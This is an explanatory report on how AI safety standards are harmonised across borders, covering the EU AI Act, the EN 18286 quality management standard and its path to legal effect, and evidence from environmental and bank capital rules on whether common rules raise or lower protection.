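# International harmonisation of AI safety standards and who shapes them

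## What AI safety standards are and how they cross borders

AI safety standards are documents that set out agreed requirements or methods for how organisations should test, manage and secure AI systems. They are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a regulator makes them binding. Harmonisation means making the rules or standards of different countries the same, or at least compatible. Technical committees, executive agencies, summit participants and companies write most of the AI standards meant for more than one country, and legislatures vote on few of them.

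An employer in Lyon might use software to rank 400 job applicants by their CVs and pick the top five. The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), lists a nearly identical tool as an example of a high-risk system under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Software that only schedules interviews is not subject to the high-risk duties. From 2 December 2027, the company that sells the ranking tool must run a documented risk management system and be ready to show it to a regulator. That date follows a sixteen-month postponement, according to the National Law Review.

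The Act covers risk management in about a page. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from two linked European standards bodies, sets out the working method. Under the draft, the firm writes down what the tool is for and what misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a manager running the same ranking on current staff to choose whom to make redundant. It identifies hazards, such as low scores for people with gaps in their employment, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It decides how much risk it will accept, and redesigns or restricts the tool if the estimate is higher. It then judges the remaining risk and keeps collecting information after the sale. The records go into a "risk management file", which the firm can show the regulator.

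A companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a decision on it in the EU's Official Journal. Firms that follow the standard now get a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume they meet the legal requirements it covers. The standard is voluntary, but firms that don't follow it must prove their compliance another way. Providers that breach their duties under the Act face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*.

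### Laws, standards and promises

People use "rules", "standards" and "codes" loosely in AI policy, and the differences matter mostly when somebody disobeys.

| Text | Who adopts it | What follows from breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature | Fines, bans on sale or lawsuits |
| Regulation | A ministry or agency, using a power that a law gives it | Penalties under the parent law |
| Technical standard | A standards body, through expert committees | Nothing in itself; the firm may lose a contract, a certificate or a legal presumption |
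| Code of practice | Often a regulator, with the firms concerned | Nothing in itself; the regulator may look harder, and can punish a breach of any legal duty behind the code |
| Voluntary commitment | The company or government that makes it | Bad publicity, and occasionally a claim that the promise misled customers |

An EU "Regulation", such as the AI Act, is easy to misclassify. It belongs in the top row because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopt it as a law. Trade lawyers use different terms. A Jean Monnet Program (2025) teaching text explains that a "technical regulation" is mandatory and a "standard" is voluntary. An exporter cannot sell a product that fails a technical regulation, but can ignore a standard and still sell to anyone willing to buy.

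Standards and codes get their legal force from laws, and lawmakers can take it away. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have given firms a rebuttable presumption of compliance tied to risk management frameworks. In May 2026, a month before that law was due to take effect, the state replaced it with one that has no such presumption, as Mondaq reports. This made the frameworks less useful to defendants in Colorado, although the frameworks themselves had not changed. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI models also depends on a law. Signing the code is optional, but *Article 101*, on the European Commission's site, allows the Commission to fine the makers of such models up to 3% of global turnover for breaching their legal duties.

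*Decoding AI Governance*, a toolkit that the non-profit Partnership on AI wrote with Microsoft, arranges these texts by level of detail, with international declarations at the top, legislation in the middle and industry standards at the bottom. The declarations that set the aims and the standards that engineers work from mostly do not pass through a legislature, a point the toolkit does not stress.

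### Four kinds of standard, and why the numbers are missing

A terminology standard defines words, and those definitions determine how much work a firm has to do. Under the European draft on risk management, for instance, providers should take account of the "state of the art", which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. The seller of the ranking tool can therefore satisfy the definition by doing what competent rivals already do, even if researchers have a better but still experimental bias test.

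EN 18286 is a management process standard. It covers an organisation's governance, its documentation and its control over a system from design to retirement. A test method standard describes how to measure something, so that two laboratories examining the same tool get comparable figures. A performance threshold is the figure the tool has to reach.

New York City's hiring law requires a test but sets no threshold for passing it. Employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's philanthropic arm. This law does not stop an employer from using a tool with poor audit results. *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a drift among US states away from requiring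 audits and towards requiring only that workers and applicants be told that software is involved.

Europe has not set a numerical threshold either. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" but sets none. The draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so each provider chooses its own.

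Part of the difficulty is technical. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) cites systems whose behaviour is partly random and depends on data, and evaluation methods that are still immature. A CV-ranking tool that treats men and women alike on Danish CVs may not do so on Portuguese ones, so passing a test in one country is weak evidence that the tool would pass in another.

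Better measurement would not settle the matter, because setting a threshold also means deciding who bears the harm. Faveri and colleagues offer the shipping container as a model of how countries can keep different laws and still trade: each sets its own speed limits and driving hours, but all accept the same container. They grant that the example is simpler than AI, but complexity is not the only difference. Hardly anyone cares whether a container is 20 feet long or 21, as long as the cranes fit. A numerical limit on hiring bias determines how many people unfairly miss an interview and which products now on sale must be withdrawn. So although any agreed container size is better than none, a country may well prefer no common bias limit to a bad one. The European draft has an annex section headed "Variation in fundamental rights protection", which suggests that the problem arises even within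 Europe.

Process standards are easier to agree on because two firms can both conform to one while tolerating quite different amounts of harm.

### Routes across a border

The most direct way for a standard to cross borders is for other countries to adopt the same text. When CEN and CENELEC finish a European standard, their members in 34 countries must make it a national standard without alteration. Seven of those countries, including Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, are outside the EU. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced BS EN 18286, the British copy of the quality management standard, and the Estonian body EVS has its own copy, EVS-EN 18286. The same text can still have different effects in different places. The AI Act is not British law, so the standard is voluntary for a firm that ranks only applicants in Leeds. If the firm's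 tool also assesses candidates in the EU, the Act may apply to the firm directly, as Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* warns.

Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules and accepts products or tests approved under the other's. A French regulator, for example, might accept a New York auditor's report on the ranking tool. The countries don't have to negotiate common wording, but each has to trust the other's inspectors. World trade law encourages this only weakly. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, members should give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign rules as equivalent.

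A legislature or agency can also name a standard in its own law, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. If several countries cite the same international standard, their laws converge without a treaty. A dated reference usually means that edition only, and an undated one means the latest edition, a convention the European draft follows for the documents it cites. An undated reference in a statute would therefore let a standards committee change what the law requires years after the legislature voted on it.

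Governments can also spread standards through their purchasing, which Faveri and colleagues call the "power of the purse". *Governance of AI* (Felt and Pan, 2026) describes a December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office that set new purchasing and transparency requirements for the generative AI that federal agencies use. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to those agencies has to meet the requirements, whatever the law in its own country. Private contracts work the same way. If the employer in Lyon writes EN 18286 into its purchase terms, a seller in Toronto that ignores the standard is in breach, even though no Canadian statute mentions it.

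Sometimes one country's rules spread abroad without any other government acting. A firm finds it cheaper to build one version of its product that meets the rules of the strictest market it cares about, and sells that version everywhere. This route is probably weaker for software than for cars, since a developer can switch a feature off country by country. Faveri and colleagues note that large firms are far better placed to build different systems for different legal environments. A seller with a dozen staff may therefore be more likely than a large firm to ship the strictest market's version worldwide.

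### Why legislatures leave the detail to others

Legislators do not draft test plans for ranking models, and few have the expertise to do so. *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026) notes that the AI Act requires a documented quality management system but does not set out a detailed standard for one.

Speed is the other usual argument, and the evidence for it is mixed. Faveri and colleagues say that standards, codes and principles have developed far faster than laws, and they cite a count of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards. But that total doesn't show that the particular standard a law depends on will be ready in time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the sixteen-month postponement partly so that companies would have the necessary standards before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for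 AI approved*.

Ministries and standards bodies can negotiate a common text with other governments. A parliament cannot negotiate clauses with thirty-three others, and its statutes stop at the border. But a common text is hard to reopen once agreed. A parliament that dislikes one paragraph has to accept it, leave the common text, or persuade every other party to start again.

Legislatures hand over decisions about acceptable risk as well as drafting. Article 9 requires that the risk left over after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who decides. The legislature left that to a committee, whose draft standard lets the provider set the criteria. Those criteria must be objective, and a regulator can challenge the result. A legislature can take this power back, as Colorado's did, but it first has to notice the loss, and standards are harder to obtain than statutes.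 DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of the draft, went out for two months of public comment in September 2026 and cost at least €173.40.

A vote by legislators does not guarantee that a law is independent of industry, because companies can draft legislation too. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 1,804 American bills on AI and automated decisions. One template it examined reportedly came from Workday, a large human resources software company, and journalists had already traced that template to six state bills.

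### Floors, ceilings and three questions

Suppose country A requires hiring tools to shortlist women at no less than 90% of the rate for men, and country B requires 70%. In each country, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool shortlists 100 of the men. It must then shortlist at least 90 women in A and 70 in B. The two governments agree on 80%.

If the 80% is a floor, a minimum that countries may exceed, A keeps its 90 places and B rises to 80. If it is a ceiling, a level they may not exceed, A must drop to 80 and B can stay at 70, so ten women lose places and none gain. If it is a single figure that every country must match, A loses ten places and B gains ten. Under mutual recognition without a common figure, A's statute still sets 90%, but an applicant in A may encounter a tool that only B has approved, and A's own software firms will start asking why they alone must meet the higher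 number.

Harmonisation is upward when the common level is above what the stricter countries had, or would otherwise have adopted, and downward when it is below. It is hard to tell what they would otherwise have adopted. If A's parliament was about to move to 95% but dropped the bill because 80% had become the international norm, then even a floor has left A with a weaker standard than it would have had, and the text of the agreement won't show this.

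Three questions apply to any standard that crosses a border: who wrote it and under what authority, whether agreeing on a common text raised or lowered the level of protection, and how much say industry, governments and the public each had. If a standard sets only a process, there is no figure to compare, so answering the second question means looking at what firms do differently afterwards. The third question raises the possibility of regulatory capture, in which a rule-making body serves the interests of those it regulates instead of the public. A committee filled with company engineers does not prove capture, because they may be the only people who know how the tool works. Better evidence would be that a requirement the companies opposed appeared in an early draft but not in the final one.

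## Whether common rules lowered or raised standards in banking, trade and the environment

Most AI standards are too new for anyone to judge whether they raised or lowered the level of protection. Environmental limits, bank capital rules and product standards have spread between countries for decades, and political scientists and economists have measured some of the results. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to a volume of essays on globalisation and regulation, reports that virtually all scholars who have examined the idea of a "race to the bottom" dispute it. Many people still fear such a race, in which countries that compete for business keep cutting their rules until little remains. The idea is worth considering because one common rule in banking ended up weaker than its drafters intended.

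### The case for a race to the bottom

The race-to-the-bottom argument starts with firms that can move. A steelworks that must fit filters has higher costs than a foreign rival without them. It may lose sales, relocate or threaten to relocate, and the threat alone may be enough to sway its government. This depends on the filters costing enough to matter, and the studies reviewed in Holzinger and Sommerer's *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* disagree about whether they do. In the fifteen years after a tightening of the US Clean Air Act, counties that failed the air quality standards lost jobs and output in polluting industries, compared with counties that met them. Another study found that environmental rules influenced where domestic firms built plants but not where foreign firms did. The political scientist David Vogel, whose *Trading Up* (1995) made the best-known case against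 the race to the bottom, argued that in all but a handful of industries, compliance costs are too low to force rich countries to choose between strict rules and competitiveness.

Even if firms move, there is no race to the bottom unless governments respond by weakening their rules. To do that, they must care more about keeping a steelworks than about the voters who breathe its smoke. Governments do seem to put firms first when they tax capital, and those taxes have fallen much as the argument predicts. But voters probably notice smog sooner than a corporate tax rate, so governments may be less willing to relax pollution rules.

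Governments could stop the competition by agreeing on a common rule, but they would have to vote on it. Suppose five countries would accept minimum standards of at most 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on some scale. If all five must agree, they settle on 50, the "lowest common denominator". If four votes are enough, they can reach 60, and with three they can reach 70.

The main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, do not require unanimity. The political scientists Büthe and Mattli (2010) explain in *Standards for global markets* that consensus there means the absence of sustained opposition, and that an objector has to give a technical reason. The final vote needs a supermajority. A reluctant country therefore cannot keep a standard low just by disliking a stricter one, although a country with good engineers can presumably find a technical reason to object.

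Even a common minimum below the stricter countries' rules lowers protection only if it acts as a ceiling, or if firms in those countries use it to argue against going further. World trade law pushes international standards some way towards being ceilings, since WTO members must use them whenever possible as the basis for rules that affect market access. One reason for this requirement is that national standards can be used to shut out foreign goods. In 1986, for example, a Japanese safety association adopted a ski standard that no foreign manufacturer met, on the grounds that Japanese snow was different. It had kept foreign ski makers off the committee. The association withdrew the standard after the American and European governments complained, but by then the ski sales season was effectively over.

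### The California and Brussels effects

When California tightened its limits on car exhaust, most other American states soon followed. Vogel called this the "California effect". It depends on the exhaust limit being a product standard, which applies to every car sold in California wherever it was made, so a carmaker gains nothing by moving to Nevada. A rule requiring steelworks to fit filters is a process standard. It applies only to steel made inside the country, so a steelworks can escape it by moving abroad.

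Licensing a car is expensive, so manufacturers would rather do it once. A manufacturer that already builds clean cars for California has little reason to fight the same emissions limit elsewhere. It may even welcome the limit, because rivals that sell only dirtier cars would have to catch up.

Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, tested how far California influences other states, using data on each state's pollution control costs from 1977 to 1994. They found that California played at best a minor role. Their measure covers pollution control as a whole rather than car standards in particular, so the result does not contradict Vogel's account of cars. It is, however, a good reason not to extend that account to everything California regulates.

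The legal scholar Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, made a similar argument about the European Union, whose rules on privacy, chemicals and much else have spread without a treaty. She sets five conditions:

- The market is large enough that firms will not give it up.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to write rules and enforce them.
- There is the political will to make the rules strict.
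- The rules apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers, and not to capital.
- Firms cannot cheaply split their production into a strict version and a lax one.

The last condition explains why the same firm follows one rule worldwide and ignores another outside Europe. Suppose a company sells 100,000 gas heaters a year in a strict country and 300,000 in a lax one. The strict country requires a safety valve that costs €10 per heater. Making a second model without the valve would cost €4 million a year in design, testing and a separate production line. Fitting the valve to all 400,000 heaters would cost €4 million a year, while selling two models would cost €5 million, including €1 million for valves. The company therefore fits the valve everywhere, and buyers in the lax country get a safer heater than their government requires.

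If the second model costs only €2 million, two models cost €3 million in total while the single model still costs €4 million, so the company splits its range. It does so whenever the second model costs less than €3 million, which is the cost of fitting valves to the 300,000 heaters that do not legally need them. If the second model costs €4 million, as before, the company splits its range once the valve costs more than about €13.

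The company can also stop selling in the strict country. If it earns €60 per heater before paying for valves, that market is worth €6 million a year and the company stays. If the country bought only 40,000 heaters, the market would be worth €2.4 million. The company would then pull out, because fitting the valve everywhere would cost €3.4 million and keeping two models would cost €4.4 million.

### Environmental limits since 1970

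The most thorough test of these arguments comes from environmental law. *Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) uses data from national experts on 40 policies in 24 countries, 21 of them European, at ten-year intervals from 1970 to 2000. On average, 11% of the countries had adopted each policy in 1970, and 78% had by 2000. Denmark had 39 of the 40 policies by then and the United States had 17, only four more than in 1980.

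Across all 276 pairs of countries, average similarity rose from 4% in 1970 to 56% in 2000. Countries found it much easier to adopt the same policies than the same limits. By 2000, the average pair was 65% similar in which policies existed, but only 33% similar in the limits set.

If competition for business drove these changes, countries that trade heavily with each other should have converged faster, and they did not. Pairs of EU countries converged by about 3 percentage points more per decade than other pairs, though this estimate was only weakly statistically significant. For policies under a binding international rule, the gap was nearly 8 points and the estimate was more reliable. Long membership of the same international organisations also predicted convergence, even where those organisations could not make binding rules. Hungary, for example, copied German limits on heavy metals in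 industrial waste water although no EU rule required it. This fits poorly with the race-to-the-bottom argument, which predicts that process standards such as waste water limits will fall.

Countries' rules can become more similar without becoming stricter, so the direction of change needs separate evidence. Holzinger and Sommerer followed 17 numerical limits and targets in the same countries up to 2005 and counted 918 changes, of which 865 were upward and 53 downward. Sixteen of the downward changes came from a new way of measuring car exhaust. Others came from eastern European governments that replaced very strict limits, which they had never enforced, with realistic ones. The count slightly overstates the upward trend, because a country's first limit counts as upward however weak it is, and in 1970 most countries had no limits.

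Holzinger and Sommerer suggest that trade mattered so little because firms and governments anticipated the competition and sought EU rules to prevent it. A common rule works rather like a cartel, since nobody can undercut the others by polluting more, but unlike an ordinary cartel it can be enforced in court. For most of the six limits they studied, all of which the EU later made common, at least one large member state already had a limit and countries were already tightening theirs. The exception was nitrogen oxides from cars, for which no EU member in the sample had a limit a year before the EU set one. The common limit was therefore stricter than what any of them had, which is hard to explain by lowest-common-denominator voting. The study's data cannot show which motive produced the agreements.

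The studies hardly test what happens when common rules limit how strict a country can be, because nearly all the rules they cover set minimum standards, with car exhaust the main exception. They also cover laws but not enforcement. As Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge, a government that wants both a good reputation and cheap steel can pass a strict emissions limit and then not enforce it.

### Bank capital

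A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Bankers generally prefer to hold less of it, and they object most when foreign rivals are allowed to hold less. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and financial supervisors, sets the international minimum.

The first Basel accord, of 1988, grew out of a dispute in the United States over bank capital. Congress wanted American banks to hold more, and the banks replied that they were already falling behind Japanese competitors. Congress then tied the higher American requirements to an international agreement, according to the Cato Institute. More than 100 countries later adopted the accord's standards.

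Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the Basel accord offered no joint gains. In their account, American policymakers wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and the other countries agreed only after the United States used its financial market power to remove the status quo as an option. The usual view is that every country gained, because all of them wanted safer banks and would have been harmed by acting alone. If Oatley and Nabors are right, a rule can raise protection and still serve one country's industry, since capital absorbs losses whatever the motive for requiring it. Their account also exposes a gap in the lowest-common-denominator argument. The least willing member can hold out only while refusing does it little harm, and a country with a large enough market can make refusal more harmful.

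Basel I set capital requirements crudely. A bank lending €1 million to a private company had to hold €80,000 of capital (the loan multiplied by a fixed risk weight of 100% and then by 8%), whether the borrower was financially sound or close to bankruptcy. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, kept the 8% minimum, as the BIS text of the accord confirms. But it let banks, with their supervisor's approval, calculate the risk weight from their own estimate of the borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The table applies the 8% to weights from *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a copy of an annex to the accord. These weights assume a two-and-a-half-year loan on which the bank loses 45% if the borrower defaults.

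| Rule | Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital on a €1 million loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | Not used | 100% | €80,000 |
| Basel II, internal model | 0.03% | 14.44% | €11,552 |
| Basel II, internal model | 0.40% | 62.72% | €50,176 |
| Basel II, internal model | 2% | 114.86% | €91,888 |
| Basel II, internal model | 20% | 238.23% | €190,584 |

Basing capital charges on banks' own risk estimates was reasonable, since a flat charge gives a bank no reason to prefer safe borrowers. But it also meant that a bank could cut its capital requirement by being optimistic. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested whether banks did so in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the same company might have one loan whose capital charge depended on the lender's estimate and another, from a different bank, whose charge did not.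 Both banks estimated the company's chance of defaulting within a year, and the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected the capital charge.

The gap was widest where banks had most to gain, for instance at banks short of capital. Across the loans under internal models, using actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Because of the cost, only the largest banks adopted the models, and their lending grew by about 9% relative to banks that did not. Lall's (2014) study of the negotiations over Basel II and its successor describes intense battles within the banking industry over who would gain.

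Basel II kept the 8% minimum capital ratio from Basel I, but the capital behind many loans fell below what the regulators intended. The German study measures this shortfall against actual defaults, not against Basel I, so it cannot show that the old rule was safer overall. Basel III kept banks' internal models, with some corrections.

### Who wins in private standards bodies

The Basel Committee consists of public officials, but most people who write ISO and IEC standards come from industry, and their employers pay for them to attend. Firms have good commercial reasons to want common standards. *No double standards* (Schmidt and Steingress, 2022) estimates that harmonised voluntary standards contributed up to 13% of the growth in global trade. This gain comes from having the same standard, whether or not it is strict, and a firm benefits most when its products already meet that standard.

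In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in five industries, including chemicals and medical devices, in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. They received 1,385 replies, a response rate of 32%. Among the European respondents, 93% thought that standards should be developed primarily at the international level, compared with 52% of the Americans. The Americans also reported more often that the first draft of a new international standard differed from what their firm was already doing.

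In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli (2011) trace the difference between Europe and the United States to how each organises standards work at home, not to economic power. A European country usually has a single national body with a structure like ISO's, which passes news to firms and takes one agreed position to the international level. The United States has several hundred bodies that compete with one another and treat information as something to sell. By the public comment stage, the last point at which a firm can affect the technical content, 83% of European firms had typically heard about a standard that concerned them, against fewer than 70% of American firms. Once they controlled for factors such as exports and switching costs, a firm's size made no difference to how often it took part.

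AICGS (2011) reports that American standards bodies say Europe has an advantage because each country has one vote and the Europeans vote as a block. But votes come after most of the technical content is fixed, and the survey respondents attributed their successes mainly to getting involved early. In finance, by contrast, Büthe and Mattli report in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011) that American interests tend to prevail in setting international accounting rules, because American institutions are better organised in that field.

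*Beyond the transatlantic divide*, an article on standards for services, argues that institutional comparisons of this kind tend to make the differences between an American and a European model look more fixed than they are. The survey is also more than twenty years old and included no software companies and nobody from China. Its respondents all worked for firms, so it measures which firms win, not how consumers fare against them. It also doesn't show whether protection rose or fell, because when European firms win a dispute over the design of a valve, the result may be a safer valve or just one that matches European practice.

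### Which conditions AI meets

Common rules tend to raise standards when they apply to products sold in a large market, when compliance is cheap relative to the revenue from that market, and when making a second version of the product is expensive. They tend to lower standards when they apply to an activity that can move abroad, when they cap how strict standards can be, or when firms measure their own compliance and gain from a favourable result. AI meets some of the conditions in each group.

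The United States, the EU and China are each such large markets that a large developer would lose a great deal by leaving. But a developer can sell in these markets while training its models anywhere with enough chips and electricity. It can therefore avoid a rule that covers only training inside the country, much as a steelworks can avoid domestic production rules by moving abroad. A government can prevent this by allowing a model to be offered in its market only if the developer trained and tested it in a certain way, wherever that happened. A process standard then works like a product standard, provided that the regulator can check what happened in a foreign data centre.

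Costs are harder to judge because even if a safety test is cheap compared with training the model, a three-month delay while a competitor launches may be expensive.

For many AI rules, making a separate version for one country costs almost nothing, since a developer can add a warning label or apply a stricter filter for users there. The developer then has little reason to apply the same rule everywhere. But keeping dangerous material out of the training data for one country's users alone would mean training a second model. Security is also hard to divide by country, because the same safeguards against theft cover the model's files wherever its users are. A test for dangerous capabilities need not be repeated for each country either. If there is a Brussels effect in AI, it should be stronger for training, testing and security than for labels and filters.

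A developer can also withhold a model from a country more easily than a carmaker can close its dealerships. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 during a dispute with the data protection regulator. This flexibility makes a threat to leave more believable, especially against a small country, and lets a developer launch late in a strict market instead of abandoning it. Neither approach works well for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, because a user in the strict country can download the version meant for the lax one.

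The damage in banking came from Basel II letting banks estimate their own risk. The draft European standard on AI risk management similarly lets each provider set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Behn and colleagues could show that banks had underestimated their risk because default within a year is a clear outcome and the German central bank had records of it. Nobody has a comparable record of AI failures to check developers' estimates against.

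## European standards for high-risk AI and how they gain legal effect

Since 1985 the European Union has written much of its product safety law as short "essential requirements" and left private standards bodies to work out the technical detail. The AI Act does the same for high-risk AI systems. Its essential requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires each provider, the firm that puts the system on the market, to run a quality management system. The detail should come from harmonised standards, which in EU law are European standards that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support a particular law.

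EN 18286, the quality management standard, was the first for the AI Act to get through every stage of this process.

### From a request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, in which the Commission lists the legal requirements the standards bodies should cover. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission sent its first request in 2023, before Parliament and the Council had agreed on the law, and replaced it in 2025 with one that matched the final text. The committee therefore spent its first years drafting for a law whose wording could still change. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including quality management.

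JTC 21's experts draft the standards. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers. They explain the law and warn when a draft strays from it, but they don't write the text or vote on it. The Commission hopes these early warnings will keep finished standards from failing its assessment, as they often did when it left the checking to outside consultants.

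A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies collect comments. EN 18286 reached this stage on 30 October 2025. At that point, publication was planned for 31 January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026), a listing by an online seller of standards. Germans had until 20 April 2026 to comment, and could buy the draft from DIN (2026) for €149.80 or more. The national bodies' formal vote on the final text closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This left less than eight weeks for German comments submitted on the last day to have any effect, and the voting period took up part of that time.

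CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management system standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). This was half a year ahead of plan, but adoption alone had no effect under the AI Act. The Commission still had to assess the text and cite it in the Official Journal, which it did through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports.

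| Date | Step | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Creation of JTC 21 | CEN and CENELEC |
| 2023 | First standardisation request | Commission |
| 2025 | Replacement request | Commission |
| 30 October 2025 | Start of public enquiry on EN 18286 | CEN and CENELEC |
| 11 June 2026 | Close of formal vote | National standards bodies |
| 12 July 2026 | Adoption | CEN and CENELEC |
| 14 October 2026 | Presumption of conformity begins | Commission |
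| 2 December 2027 | Article 17 begins to bind sellers of hiring tools | Parliament and Council |

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it cannot rewrite one. It says it has no power to interfere with the technical content if the standard covers the legal requirements and the standards bodies followed the procedure. The legislators who passed the Act do not vote on standards, but after citation a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

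In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November on a campaign group's complaint, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews a standard's substance before approving it. The Commission had cited its first standard for the AI Act only six weeks earlier, so there was little practice under that Act to judge by.

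### What following EN 18286 proves

Under Article 17, the seller of the CV-ranking tool needs written procedures for designing and testing the tool, managing its data, handling risks, monitoring its performance after sale, reporting serious incidents and keeping records. It must also set out what each manager is responsible for. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) describes the standard as a structured way to set up, maintain and keep improving a quality management system. An inspector could check the seller's test records against its own rule on how often to test for bias. Small and medium-sized firms may meet the duty in a simplified way.

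Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance. In ordinary quality management, the customer largely decides whether a product is good. But the customer for a CV-ranking tool is the employer, who may be content with software that treats applicants unfairly. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, as a substitute because of a similar mismatch of purpose.

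A seller that follows EN 18286 gains a presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof. The regulator then has to show that the seller's quality system does not satisfy Article 17, whereas without the presumption the seller has to show that it does. A regulator with few staff may never try, so the presumption protects sellers more in practice than its wording suggests.

Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the law. The annex to EN 18286 matches them only to Article 17, on quality management systems, so the standard gives a presumption of conformity with that article alone. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the standard more broadly, as bringing consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, and mentions human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. A quality system does need procedures for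 all of these. But if a hiring tool marks women down because its training data came from a firm that rarely hired them, the seller may have followed every procedure in its quality manual and still have broken the Act's rules on data. EN 18286 gives the seller no presumption of conformity with those rules.

Sellers of hiring software assess their own tools, so the presumption of conformity does not mean that an outsider has examined them. Hiring software is in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Only the biometric uses on that list, such as face recognition, currently involve outside inspectors, which EU law calls notified bodies.

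Some EU laws on physical products let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, on every essential requirement for AI. Until these cover every requirement, an outside body must assess the product. Once they do, the quality of the standards will matter more because manufacturers will again be able to assess their own products.

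### Late drafts and a shortened procedure

The 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025 to deliver the standards. In February 2025, the Commission had about a dozen officials review every draft. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, with how the standards fitted together, and with their structure and scope.

The officials used a checklist that the Commission also planned to use for its final assessments. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and show objectively whether a product meets the law. Its requirements should concern the product, not its maker's competence or resources.

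These criteria suit a product like a gas heater better than an AI system. The Commission cited EN 18286 even though the standard is almost entirely about how a firm organises itself, because Article 17 is too. The draft on risk management may be harder to accept, because it lets providers set their own risk criteria, which the Commission could fairly regard as room for arbitrary choice. If so, the Commission will have to either send the draft back, causing more delay, or read its own checklist leniently.

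In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee committees such as JTC 21, adopted exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards. A draft approved at the enquiry stage could be published without a formal vote, and a small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts. Some members of JTC 21 objected.

There were reasons to object to the shortened procedure, which omits the formal vote and relies on a small drafting group. Comments at the enquiry stage often change the text, and the formal vote lets national bodies decide whether they can accept those changes. Without that vote, people who read only the enquiry draft may find that the published standard differs from what they approved. A small drafting group also favours experts whose employers can release them at short notice. In defence of the measures, a formal vote allows only a yes or a no at a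 stage when hardly anyone wants to start again, and it takes time that the committee did not have. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote, so it does not test the shortened procedure.

The other standards are well behind. For logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, Europe intends to adopt a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Smith reported that the experts had reached consensus on this draft by the time EN 18286 went to enquiry, but EN 18286 still overtook it. The risk management draft went out for public comment in Germany only in September 2026. None of the standards for the other nine areas appears to have been cited by early December 2026.

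EN 18286 took just under eight months to go from the start of German comments to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard around May 2027, about seven months before the duties begin. The shortened procedure could bring citation forward, but a failed assessment would probably use up those seven months.

### The postponement

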